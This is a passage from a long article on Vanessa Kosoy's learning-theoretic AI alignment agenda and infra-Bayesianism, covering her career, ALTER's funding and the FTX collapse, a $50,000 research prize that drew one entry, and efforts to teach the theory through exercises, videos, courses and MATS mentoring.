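# Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER and the research community around the learning-theoretic agenda

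## The research programme and its few researchers, up to 2021

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician in Israel who works on AI alignment, the problem of making sure very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to define agents, their goals and alignment mathematically, using the theory of what a learner can find out from data and what resources that takes. The hope is that a designer could one day prove an AI system aligned, much as a cryptographer argues for the security of a cipher. A few small organisations have backed the work: first the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, then ALTER, an Israeli charity, and more recently CORAL, the research group through which Kosoy now pursues the agenda.

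### From software to MIRI

Kosoy took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and went into industry instead of academia. She spent more than fifteen years in software, mostly on computer vision, and at various times led a team, consulted and ran a startup. She later told the interviewer Will Petillo that her turn to AI began with curiosity about a paper on general intelligence by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. She then found LessWrong, a blog on rationality and AI, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's first researcher. She became convinced that a capable AI need not care about people when she saw the claim in mathematical form, with an optimiser representing the agent and a utility function representing its values, because nothing in the mathematics required those values to be human. She did her first research in her free time and posted it on LessWrong. She was then invited to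 workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her for the research.

Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) reports that MIRI's research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators until 2015. After a summer fundraiser brought in $632,011 that year, MIRI made the role a paid position for researchers based elsewhere, who spent "significant amounts of time" on its research projects. Bourgon names seven people who contributed as associates in 2015, including Kosoy.

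She worked on logical uncertainty, the question of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to claims it could settle in principle but has no time to compute. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) treats the answer to a hard computational problem as a random quantity and looks for the best estimate an algorithm can produce in a limited running time. In August of that year, MIRI (2016) listed her as one of six people who would focus on this and related questions. She still held the associateship in March 2021, when Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, said in introducing her that she had written three papers and now worked on alignment full time. Kosoy says additional money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, made the full-time work possible.

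### What the agenda tries to prove

Kosoy published a statement of the whole programme in 2018. It starts from the possibility that people will get only one attempt at building an AI far more capable than themselves. Testing is then a weak guide, because nobody could learn from that AI's failure and try again, and results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones unless a theory explains when they do. The statement divides the work into a definition of general intelligence, methods for an AI to learn human values, protection against hostile agents that might arise inside an AI's own reasoning, and an analysis of self-improvement.

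Nearly all of this work relies on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark, such as the best strategy available to someone who already knew how the world worked. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner has in that sense learned its world. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss. Such theorems are common in machine learning, and many of the people who prove them have no interest in catastrophic risk. They become safety theorems when the reward represents something people want. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes gives the deliberately crude example that if the objective is to kill nobody, a guaranteed good score guarantees few deaths.

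Most of the known bounds assumed that no mistake is permanent, or allowed many fatal mistakes during training. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why permanent mistakes make learning difficult, using an example with two actions. An agent receives a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action *a*, but once it takes action *b*, it receives 0 in every later round. In a second world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so every algorithm fails badly in at least one of them.

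Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand over any decision to an advisor, such as a human operator. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under it. If it has good grounds to think the action is safe, it takes it; otherwise the advisor acts and the agent watches. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never steps into a trap and has at least some small chance of choosing the best action. She proves that regret grows no faster than the three-quarters power of the planning horizon, and that the number of hand-overs grows roughly as the one-quarter power. If the horizon becomes sixteen times as long, the bound on regret rises eightfold and the number of hand-overs roughly doubles. The proof covers only a finite list of hypotheses with finitely many states and actions, which is far simpler than what an AI would face in the real world.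 Much of the safety also depends on the advisor already knowing how to avoid traps.

### A world too large for the learner

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world it can consider. The delegation theorem, like almost all theory of this kind, assumes that this class contains the true description, an assumption called realizability. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge to what actually happens if realizability holds, but not otherwise.

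The assumption that the truth is among a learner's hypotheses can hold only if the world is simpler than the learner. Kosoy points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) that a learner is always more complex than any one of its hypotheses, because it has to compute with all of them. A robot in a city can't meet this condition, because the city contains the robot. The robot also can't hold a perfect model of itself, because it could look up the model's prediction of its next move and do the opposite.

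Two learners facing each other have the same problem. Suppose learner A uses 1,000 steps of computation on each round. For learner B to run A as one hypothesis among several, B must use more than 1,000 steps. For A to run B, A would have to use more steps than B, but it uses fewer. This is called the grain-of-truth problem. Each player should give at least a little probability to the way the other really behaves, but if both learners work by running their hypotheses, at most one of them can do so.

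MIRI's researchers already had one answer, which was to equip their imagined agents with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about other agents with the same device. Bourgon reports that Jan Leike used it to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Kosoy told Filan that she found the solution fragile, because the agents must be coordinated beforehand on which type of oracle and prior they use, and agents meeting for the first time would not be.

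### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed an alternative, infra-Bayesianism, with Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe the world only in part, and the agent plans for the worst case that fits it.

Kosoy's 2017 paper had laid the groundwork by dealing with prediction. An example of the problem is an infinite string of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest follow no computable pattern. Every hypothesis that predicts the whole string is wrong, but the partial claim about the repeated bits is true. Kosoy represented such a claim by the set of all probability distributions that agree with it. She proved that, for any countable list of these claims, there is a forecaster whose predictions come to agree with every true claim on the list.

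A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used in place of a single distribution when some uncertainty cannot be assigned probabilities. "Convex" means that any blend of two members is also a member. For one coin, it is a range for the chance of heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Filan asked why one could not average over the set and proceed as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about things the hypothesis was meant to leave open.

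Suppose an agent that plans for the worst case chooses between two options each round. Option A gives an average reward between 0.4 and 0.7, and that average may vary within those limits with no pattern to learn. Option B gives a reward of exactly 0.5. An agent that knew these limits would choose B every time, because A's worst case is 0.4. The benchmark over 10,000 rounds is therefore a total reward of 5,000.

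A learner does not know the limits at the start. Another hypothesis on its list may have A paying at least 0.6, and it has to try A to find out. If it chooses A for 1,000 rounds at 0.4 and B for the other 9,000, it earns 4,900 and its regret is 100. A learner that assumed A would pay 0.55, the midpoint of its range, and always chose A could earn only 4,000. If A paid 0.7 throughout, always choosing B would earn 2,000 less than always choosing A, but this difference would not count as regret. This kind of repeated choice is a robust bandit, for which Kosoy derived regret bounds in a later master's thesis.

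Worst-case planning also helped Kosoy and Appel analyse puzzles that MIRI had long written about. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor, Omega, has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box leave with the million, but causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, recommends taking both.

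A player cannot simulate Omega, a predictor that is simulating the player, so the hypothesis class also leaves out this world. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves Omega's prediction open and adds that a false prediction would lead to infinite reward. No observation contradicts this, because Omega does not err. The agent plans for the worst case, which is never infinite reward, so it always assumes that Omega has predicted correctly, in which case taking one box is better. The method fails in a version with transparent boxes, where the outcome depends on what the player would do if it saw a full box, which may never appear. Kosoy told Filan about two repairs and called both "a little hacky".

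Two authors published the theory online in late 2020 as a sequence of posts. By March 2021 they were still planning the first paper, and their list of unfinished work included game theory, logic, agents that are part of the physical world they reason about, and regret bounds for anything beyond toy settings.

### The dispute over theory

Critics could object that such abstract work by so few people will come too late or will describe systems nobody builds. Byrnes made the second objection at length, while urging Kosoy to carry on. The learners in her theorems keep a list of hypotheses and adjust the weight on each. Byrnes suspects that such methods will stall far below human ability, because inventing new concepts takes a learner that actively pursues promising thoughts, as brains do. Such a learner has its own aims while it learns, and they may be the wrong ones. Any regret bound for it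 would have to account for that danger directly, and Byrnes doubts that general learning theory will solve the problem as a by-product. Infra-Bayesianism might also need more computing power than anyone has.

Kosoy replied in the comments that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior (an initial spread of belief over hypotheses). She believes that deep learning systems already satisfy such bounds, but that theorists have yet to identify the prior and the rate. If she is right, her theorems describe the same kind of algorithm that real systems use. Her reply doesn't resolve Byrnes's worry about what a proof would have to contain, because the proof has yet to be found.

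MIRI later turned towards outreach and policy because it believed too little time remained to develop the theory. Kosoy disagreed, telling Petillo that regulation can only delay dangerous AI, which raises the question "buying us time for what?" She expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk, but she made that forecast before the systems of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence now.

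Petillo asked why researchers should not first collect data on existing systems and then build theories from the patterns. Kosoy's main argument in reply was that trends measured on today's AI give no warning of a later abrupt change, and that developers may switch to algorithms that behave quite differently. Climate scientists can trust their projections because physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas AI researchers have measurements but no comparable theory. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so theorists can study them before anyone has built or run them.

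Kosoy saw three routes from the theory to working systems. A future theory of deep learning might connect with the theory of agents, or the theory of agents might yield new algorithms that replace deep learning. If neither happened, engineers could design systems by analogy with simple algorithms proven safe. The first two routes depended on discoveries not yet made, and the third would leave the system people actually used without a safety proof. Kosoy granted that her kind of research had little contact with experiments, but she thought the bottleneck was the number of people: "we just need more theorists."

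The 2018 statement had invited other researchers to take up some or all of the agenda, but they first had to understand the posts. An agent that updates each distribution in a credal set separately can end up abandoning a plan it had good reason to make. The full theory therefore replaces credal sets with more general objects, which the posts build from cones in infinite-dimensional spaces. Byrnes, who was working on the same problem, admitted that he had trouble understanding parts of Kosoy's view, and he spent much of his essay explaining it in plain language. Contributors also had to do original mathematics. Kosoy, who by then was also on the board of ALTER, later took on trainees through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes an ideal candidate with experience of "proving difficult original theorems" and of turning a vague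 idea into a rigorous problem, and with a background in the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis.

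## ALTER, the hired mathematician and the 50,000 dollar prize, 2021 to 2023

ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gave Kosoy a way to pay other mathematicians to work on the agenda. David Manheim, who had worked on biological risks, AI risk and policy, began setting up the charity in 2021 to build an academic and policy group in Israel for preventing global catastrophes. The following June, Manheim (2022) announced in *ALTER Israel* that the charity had launched and had money for several projects.

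Kosoy described herself as a member of ALTER's board in a job advertisement in April 2022, and MATS lists her as an executive board member. On her profile page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she also gives her title as director of AI research at ALTER. Neither Kosoy nor MATS calls her a founder in these sources. The board had eight members by the end of 2023, after Yonatan Cale and Shahar Avin joined.

### The first money

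By July 2022 ALTER had received $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $320,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These totals come from *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists its grant as general support and names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the donor.

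The Effective Altruism Funds figure probably overstates what ALTER itself received. It matches the sum of three grants to Manheim, $155,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists the largest, $80,000, as a grant for research on the structure of AI risk, not for starting a charity. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *May-August 2021*, report $5,000 for the legal and accounting costs of setting up ALTER. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, report $70,000 for six months of salary, which let Manheim work at ALTER after FHI, his planned employer, turned out to be unable to pay him.

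Kosoy's agenda was one of several causes at ALTER. The charity pressed the Israeli government to add iodine to salt, because it estimated that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in the country by four points. It also worked with the foreign ministry on Israel's participation in the Biological Weapons Convention, which Israel had not joined.

In October 2022 ALTER held a two-day conference on AI safety at the Technion, a university in Haifa, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as a speaker. ALTER's *Announcing AISIC 2022* (2022) describes the main audience as people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. The organisers wanted to introduce them to the field and did not ask for new research. ALTER found Ram Rachum through the conference. He became its first AI safety fellow and wrote several papers on how artificial agents cooperate. Kosoy worked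 on a quite different topic and needed someone who could prove theorems in a theory that hardly anyone else had learned.

### The hired mathematician

Kosoy advertised for that person on 19 April 2022. Applicants needed a record of proving original theorems, and the person hired would work on open problems from the agenda with little or no guidance. The job was remote and paid between $60,000 and $180,000 a year. The notice reached readers beyond the alignment forums when the popular blog Astral Codex Ten mentioned it that month, according to Scene Wiki's *ALTER*, an index to the blog.

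Commenters under the advertisement argued over whether the pay could attract established academics. A tenured academic would also have had to leave a permanent post for one that depended on grants to a charity about a year old. The money for this job came from FTX, which went bankrupt in November, less than seven months after the advertisement.

By then, ALTER had hired a mathematician, Vadim Weinstein. In its update for the end of 2022, ALTER wrote that he had been working with Kosoy and that it was excited about "potential progress". It was also looking for someone else to pay for his work, and several people wanted to, but nothing was final.

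The bankruptcy disrupted the rest of the charity too. ALTER stopped using the FTX grant and kept the money in a separate account, in case it could go to the people FTX had defrauded. Because ALTER had accepted that grant, its bank barred it from receiving money from international organisations, which delayed unrelated grants. ALTER thought it could solve the problem within months and might borrow from EA Israel, a local effective altruism group, in the meantime. Even if the delayed grants arrived, it had enough money to operate only until the end of 2023, a year less than planned.

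By June 2023 ALTER had largely resolved its banking problems, but it listed the appointment under "Challenges and Missteps" and described the hire as "not as successful as hoped" (ALTER, 2023). None of the three updates it published that year mentions a paper or theorem that came out of Weinstein's work.

ALTER did not explain what had gone wrong, but the changes it announced suggest a cause. Kosoy would give future researchers more of her time and guidance, and ALTER would hire people only once it understood their concrete plans for working on the agenda. Both changes reversed the terms of the 2022 advertisement, which had left the researcher largely alone with a list of open problems. ALTER also wanted a research manager, a post it called critical, but had no money for one. Losing the FTX grant may also have hurt, since it left Weinstein's funding in doubt a few months into the job.

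New money for the agenda arrived fairly soon. The winner of a donor lottery promised to pay for another researcher. In such a lottery, donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. At the end of the year, ALTER (2023) reported a grant of $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment, almost as much as FTX had given for all of ALTER's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $23,000.

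ALTER also reached a settlement with the managers of the FTX bankruptcy and returned what it had not spent. It had spent or committed about a third of the grant before the collapse. If that means a third of the full $320,000, it returned a little over $210,000.

A separate American project, not ALTER, hired the second researcher, Gergely Szűcs, and managed the money that donors had given for the post. Ashgro, which handles finances for projects without their own charity, ran the accounts. Szűcs also taught the theory to newcomers. At the end of 2023 he was finishing a project on extending infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world, and he planned to work on regret bounds next.

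### The rules of the prize

While Weinstein was still new to the work, Kosoy also tried to find people through a contest. On 18 September 2022 she announced, on behalf of ALTER, a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda, with a deadline of 1 October 2023. One reader welcomed the long notice, having missed earlier contests because they closed so soon after opening.

Kosoy listed eight topics. Four were about infra-Bayesianism: its logic, its physical extension, its use in a setting called Turing reinforcement learning, and whether it helps with the grain-of-truth problem when many learners play games against one another. Another was superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to make the same choice, and so can cooperate where standard game theory predicts they will not. Kosoy had conjectures connecting it to a type of equilibrium and wanted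 someone to study them.

Two more topics started from a definition of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A contestant could work out the definition's mathematical properties or use it to build a formal model of an AI learning what people value.

The remaining topic was learning in a world with traps, which Kosoy had earlier addressed by giving the agent an advisor. Without an advisor, the agent can at least choose the plan with the best average result over its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example with two actions, an agent that is 90 per cent sure of the first world would take action *a* and accept a one-in-ten chance of losing all later reward.

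Such a plan is called Bayes-optimal. It is easy to find in an example this small, but the general problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no fast method will always solve it. Kosoy suggested restricting the search to agents with a limited number of internal states, which might make the calculation manageable. She also suggested starting with a policy already known to be safe and improving it.

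A winning entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". Kosoy gave examples of existing work that would have qualified when it was new: her 2017 theorem on forecasting from partial claims, two theorems about agents that cannot observe their own rewards, a definition from the foundations of infra-Bayesianism, and the central definition of its physical extension. All of these were by Kosoy or Appel.

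People could enter alone or in teams by submitting a LessWrong post or a preprint. Kosoy confirmed in the comments that they could also publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. She excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported, ALTER's board, the judges, and the judges' close relatives and partners, which ruled out both Kosoy and Weinstein.

Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each judge would give every finalist a score from 0 to 4. The maximum total was 16, which implies four judges, and an entry needed at least 12 to win. An entry could therefore win despite a 0 from one judge if the other three gave it a 4. If no finalist reached 12, ALTER would keep the main prize. If several tied for the highest score, they would share the prize. ALTER would announce the winner but not the scores.

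The winner would also be considered for a research job at ALTER like the one Kosoy had advertised in April. She did not guarantee an offer, but she described such hires as "my foremost reason for organizing this prize". She did not promise contestants any mentoring, because she wanted the contest to identify hires who could work with little guidance. She did expect to have time to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel answered technical questions on a Discord server that contestants could ask to join.

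### One entry

After the contest closed, a reader asked whether anyone had entered. Kosoy replied that there had been "exactly one submission" and that it had not merited the prize. ALTER kept the money, and the fast track led to no hires. Kosoy did not explain in her reply why so few people had taken part, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The scoring can have affected only the one person or team that entered, but the published standard could have discouraged many more people, because they could see before they started that an ordinary result would not be enough. At least one reader was discouraged and wrote under the announcement, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough to make any sort of meaningful contributions here." Some of those who stayed away were presumably right about their chances, and a lower standard would have brought in more entries without finding Kosoy the colleague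 she wanted.

The lack of mentoring probably mattered more, given what happened with the hire. By June 2023, with almost four months of the contest left, ALTER had concluded that its next researcher should get more guidance than the first. Contestants, however, still had to learn the theory on their own. Kosoy's offer to comment on proposals helped only those who already understood enough to write a good one. A contestant who began in September 2022 also had to work from an older statement of the agenda and scattered technical posts. Kosoy's long update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, came out the following April, when less than half the contest remained.

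The announcement probably reached few people with the right training. Kosoy posted it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and a comment under a list of AI safety prizes linked to it. Those places reach people who care about AI risk, but few of them specialize in learning theory or functional analysis. Still, the subject was open to some others. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, a list of posts on the theory, includes Viktoria Malyasova's *Fixed points in mortal population games* from March 2023, which falls under one of the eight topics, though nothing public connects it to the prize.

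The prize was also poor compared with a salary. A contestant with a one in three chance of winning, by their own estimate, could expect about $16,700 on average, which someone on the lowest salary in Kosoy's advertisement would earn in under three and a half months. Learning the theory and proving a new theorem could easily take longer, and ALTER paid nothing in the meantime. The prize was a better deal for academics who could publish the result elsewhere, but they would first have had to choose Kosoy's problems over those of their own field.

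The most convincing of these explanations is that contestants had to learn a difficult theory largely alone and without pay before they could tell whether they had any chance. A general lack of interest is less likely, because in December 2023, less than three months after the deadline, ALTER reported that well over 100 people had answered a call for anyone interested in mathematical AI alignment. However, that field is wider than Kosoy's agenda, and filling in a form takes minutes, while an entry could take months. ALTER began putting the respondents in touch with one another.

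## Teaching the theory to newcomers, 2022 to 2025

Many able readers gave up partway through the original posts on infra-Bayesianism. In March 2022, six months before ALTER announced its prize, MIRI tried to hire someone to fix this. Abram Demski (2022), in *[Closed] Job Offering*, wrote that several people had told him they "bounced off" the theory, and he was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. Demski, a MIRI researcher, had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still could not use the ideas confidently in his own work.

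Demski thought infra-Bayesianism was worth the trouble because it dealt with decisions as well as predictions. Logical induction, an earlier MIRI theory, limits how badly an agent's predictions can go wrong. But an agent can predict nearly everything correctly and still make a disastrous choice, so a limit on the reward it loses through its decisions matters more for safety. He saw infra-Bayesianism as a systematic way to prove such limits.

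Applicants had to understand all of the mathematics, which drew on topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and be able to explain and edit well. Their likely tasks were writing new explanations from scratch, helping with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and editing later posts.

### Why readers gave up

One commenter with a background in mathematics had also given up on the posts. The commenter wrote that it was hard to tell whether learning the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Another thought that Kosoy's interview on AXRP (2021) was the first explanation to make sense. A third wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, because everything available was either very informal or very long. Someone else proposed a wiki, so that people could improve the explanations without first mastering the whole theory.

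A more patient commenter pointed out that the posts were original research being explained for nearly the first time. Causal graphs, now a standard tool for reasoning about cause and effect, had existed since the 1980s and took decades to become widely understood.

One of the theory's creators also replied, suggesting that some readers had struggled with material they might not need. Much of the difficulty came from the rule for updating beliefs, which has to keep an agent from abandoning its own good plans. The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. The main novelty was combining such beliefs with reinforcement learning theory. The creator added that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice than a good update rule, and that it was still unclear how general the mathematical objects had to be.

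The advertisement also reached mathematicians outside AI safety. In *Infrabayesianism*, Morgan Rogers (2022) passed it on to an online forum for category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Rogers hoped people there might spot flaws in the theory's abstractions, but nobody replied in the thread. The category theorists' wiki, nLab, has an entry on infra-Bayesianism that is a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023.

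A reader later asked under the advertisement whether MIRI had hired someone and whether they had produced anything. The answer was just "Yes", so it is unclear which of the later teaching materials, if any, came from that hire.

### Exercises, videos and a course

Before the advertisement, adamShimi (2021) had already rewritten the main ideas as a 28-minute read in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*. He found Kosoy and Appel good at giving intuitions and blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity.

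Appel thought that people could learn only so much by reading, so he wrote a set of problems that lead the reader to invent the basic theory. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), published that September, is a polished version of the set. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added definitions, commentary and proof sketches during a research fellowship.

The problems build up to a theorem about two ways of describing a belief. For example, if a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, an agent that plans for the worst case values a ticket paying $1 on heads at $0.30 and a ticket paying $1 on tails at $0.55, because the chance of tails could be that low. The two tickets together always pay $1, so the agent values the pair at $1, even though the separate values add up to only $0.85. If the agent had a single probability for heads, the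 separate values would also add up to $1.

The range of probabilities therefore determines how the agent values every bet. In the exercises, the reader proves the converse, that any way of valuing bets that meets a few conditions comes from taking the worst case over some set, whose members are slightly more general than probability distributions. A researcher can then use whichever description makes a proof easier. One reader who posted solutions in the comments wrote at the end, "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

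Another reader posted a complete set of solutions on a blog. The most prominent of the testers was Viktoria Malyasova, who later wrote the post on mortal population games. The exercises were less useful to people who had never written a proof. One commenter warned that such readers might get stuck or wrongly think they had proved something. Appel also conceded that the first sheet was rather distant from much of the later research.

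For people who wanted an overview, Parker and Garrod released a series of beginners' videos three weeks after the exercises. The first four cover the background, and later ones show how the theory might be used in an alignment proposal. The team had spent about 400 hours between them, equivalent to ten weeks of full-time work for one person, learning infra-Bayesianism well enough to explain it, though extending the theory would take more. They spent another 320 hours making the videos.

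The online course that Gergely Szűcs taught in March and April 2025 required much less. Szűcs and Kōshin, who handled the logistics, planned six weeks with a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems each week, or about 24 hours in all. Students needed the skill of a university mathematics major but no degree. They applied by solving two problems, one meant to be fairly easy and the other hard. ARIA, a British government research funder, made it possible to refund the full $200 fee to anyone who completed the course.

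The course was a trial for a longer one and covered only classical learning theory, the first step toward infra-Bayesianism. Topics included how much data a learner needs and how it should choose among options with unknown rewards. Students who finished it would still have had to learn infra-Bayesianism, which Demski's acquaintances had failed to learn, but they would have started with the right background.

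The theory also kept changing while people were trying to teach it. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers against starting with their 2020 post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, because its notation is obsolete. A newer series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, explains why an agent might need such a theory, then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and traps, before generalising it.

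Preparation remained slow even with these materials. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) describes another group's attempt to write research guides for newcomers. The work required so much preliminary reading and mathematics that it delayed the start of the group's programme. The organiser planned to begin the next attempt with a reading list that included the newer series and Appel's exercises.

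### Kosoy's scholars at MATS

MATS gave newcomers regular contact with Kosoy, which exercises and videos could not. It chooses mentors first and then lets them select scholars for their own projects. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, it accepted 63 of 429 applicants that winter. Most scholars worked in Berkeley with free housing and office space, and a partner organisation offered stipends of $4,800 a month. Just over half of their final presentations involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. MATS wanted to support a wider range of research approaches, and it chose mentors partly on whether their agenda might start a new paradigm.

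Kosoy mentored MATS scholars in the winter of 2022 and again a year later. Applicants had to solve a set of mathematical problems. MATS also pointed them to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism by David Matolcsi, so they could read the case against the theory before committing. Kosoy held a one-hour group call with the scholars each week, answered written questions within a day or two, and commented in detail on their drafts. She later released *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, recorded for one of her cohorts, for other newcomers to use.

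Scholars usually took an idea that Kosoy had sketched and worked it out in detail. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, scholars from the first cohort developed a formal language for stating hypotheses. An agent could then measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of its description and give simpler hypotheses more weight. The language worked for hypotheses about finite sets. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* also reports several failed attempts to give a consistent meaning to a more powerful version of the language, which allows statements about other statements.

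The trouble began because the mathematics required the result of joining two claims with "and" to change gradually as the claims changed. Suppose one claim puts a quantity at exactly *x* and another puts it at exactly *y*. As *x* and *y* move closer together, the claims become almost identical but still contradict each other, until the numbers meet and the contradiction suddenly disappears. Every repair the scholars tried caused a problem somewhere else.

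A project from the second cohort became a paper, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Çataltepe and Kosoy, 2024). Many learning algorithms slow down as the number of states in their model of the world grows, and even a world that is easy to describe can have an enormous number of states. If a world follows 20 rules, each of which a two-state machine can track, a single machine that tracks them all may need 2<sup>20</sup> states, or just over a million. Çataltepe and Kosoy developed a way to build large machines out of small ones, which keeps the description short. They also proved conditions under which such machines run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The results cover only machines that involve no chance, and Çataltepe and Kosoy call some of them "elementary". Kosoy was still offering string machines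 as a project for newcomers in 2025.

### How two learners might come to cooperate

Another scholar worked on the grain-of-truth problem, in which two equally powerful learners can't both include the other among their hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, published by May 2024, expands a draft by Kosoy and describes an algorithm that might let such learners cooperate anyway.

Each player begins with a finite list of hypotheses about what the other may do. It discards any that its experience has contradicted, picks one of the remaining hypotheses under which it can earn the highest reward, and plays the best strategy for that hypothesis. When events contradict the hypothesis, the player picks again.

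Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player starts with the most attractive hypothesis, that the other will cooperate whatever happens, so both defect. They each get 1 instead of the 3 they expected and discard the hypothesis. They then try hypotheses that would give them slightly less, perhaps that the other player will put up with being exploited most of the time, and these fail too. Both players gradually lower their demands until they reach a pair of rewards that the game can provide.

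They still have to start cooperating in the same round. The post's solution is a type of hypothesis that works like a password. A player might believe, for instance, that if it plays "cooperate, defect, defect", the other will cooperate from then on for as long as it does the same. If only one player has finished its password, it may see the other defect and drop the hypothesis. But if both have long lists of passwords of varying lengths, they should eventually each finish one in the same round. From then on, neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, so they keep cooperating without either needing to contain a model of the other.

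This last part is a conjecture, but the post does prove that a player whose list includes a true hypothesis will, in the long run, earn at least as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The player always acts on a hypothesis that guarantees at least as much as the true one. As long as nothing contradicts that hypothesis, the player earns roughly the guaranteed amount, apart from a limited number of rounds. The list is finite, so the player can be wrong only a finite number of times, and the resulting losses become negligible over a long enough game.

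The proof assumes that no mistake is permanent, which rules out an opponent who answers a single defection by defecting forever. The hypotheses also can't involve probabilities, only what is possible. With three or more players, two may settle on a deal that leaves out the third, and the outcome can be worse than one that was available to them.

Kosoy later reviewed the post, warning that she was hardly impartial. She thought it introduced a new and interesting solution concept (a description of where play in a game ends up). But she called the argument for it "pretty informal", with not even a rigorous conjecture yet, and concluded that "the jury is still very much out". With a few months of mentoring, a scholar had turned a private draft into a readable account with two modest proofs and a list of problems for others to work on.

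### Mentoring compared with a prize

Commenters under Demski's advertisement had already argued about whether a prize could attract people to this kind of work. One suggested a bounty, since an earlier contest for alignment proposals seemed to have gone well. Another replied that bounties suit small, varied contributions, and said they would not take on a long, difficult project for a chance of winning, particularly if the result depended on someone's subjective judgement. A compromise was to pay for tasks that took a couple of weeks and then offer jobs to those who did them well.

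ALTER's prize that September had the features the second commenter objected to, and it drew one entry. MATS was closer to the compromise, since scholars received a stipend whether or not their project succeeded and could start from an existing idea. The logic and the grain-of-truth problem had both been prize topics, and mentored scholars made some progress on each. At the MATS rate, $50,000 would have paid one person's stipend for a little over ten months.

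Unlike the prize, mentoring took up the mentor's time. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 95 per cent said that another scholar would leave them less time for their own projects, and Kosoy was one of very few people who could supervise this work. She also learned less from mentoring than from the prize about whether someone could do research alone, because the haggling post, the logic and the string machines all began with her ideas.

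Still, Kosoy (2023), in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, reported that a scholar from the first cohort now held a long-term position working on the agenda. She did not name the scholar, but it was probably Szűcs, who by early 2025 had been working with her for two years. She added that the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished, but did not say what the other scholars had gone on to do.

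Kosoy also tried to train people outside MATS. She had planned internships in Israel but postponed them indefinitely in October 2023 because of the war. In February 2025, *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) proposed a paid three-month summer programme for two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, with weekly calls and a two-week workshop. The best participants would become leading candidates for grants or jobs on the agenda. Kosoy could not raise the money and directed applicants to a fellowship run by PIBBSS, another AI safety research organisation.

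## From ALTER to a separate laboratory, 2024 to 2026

Kosoy had more success raising money for research than for training. The British funder ARIA paid for "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", a project Kosoy led at ALTER, as part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA published the programme's call for proposals in theory, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), in April of that year.

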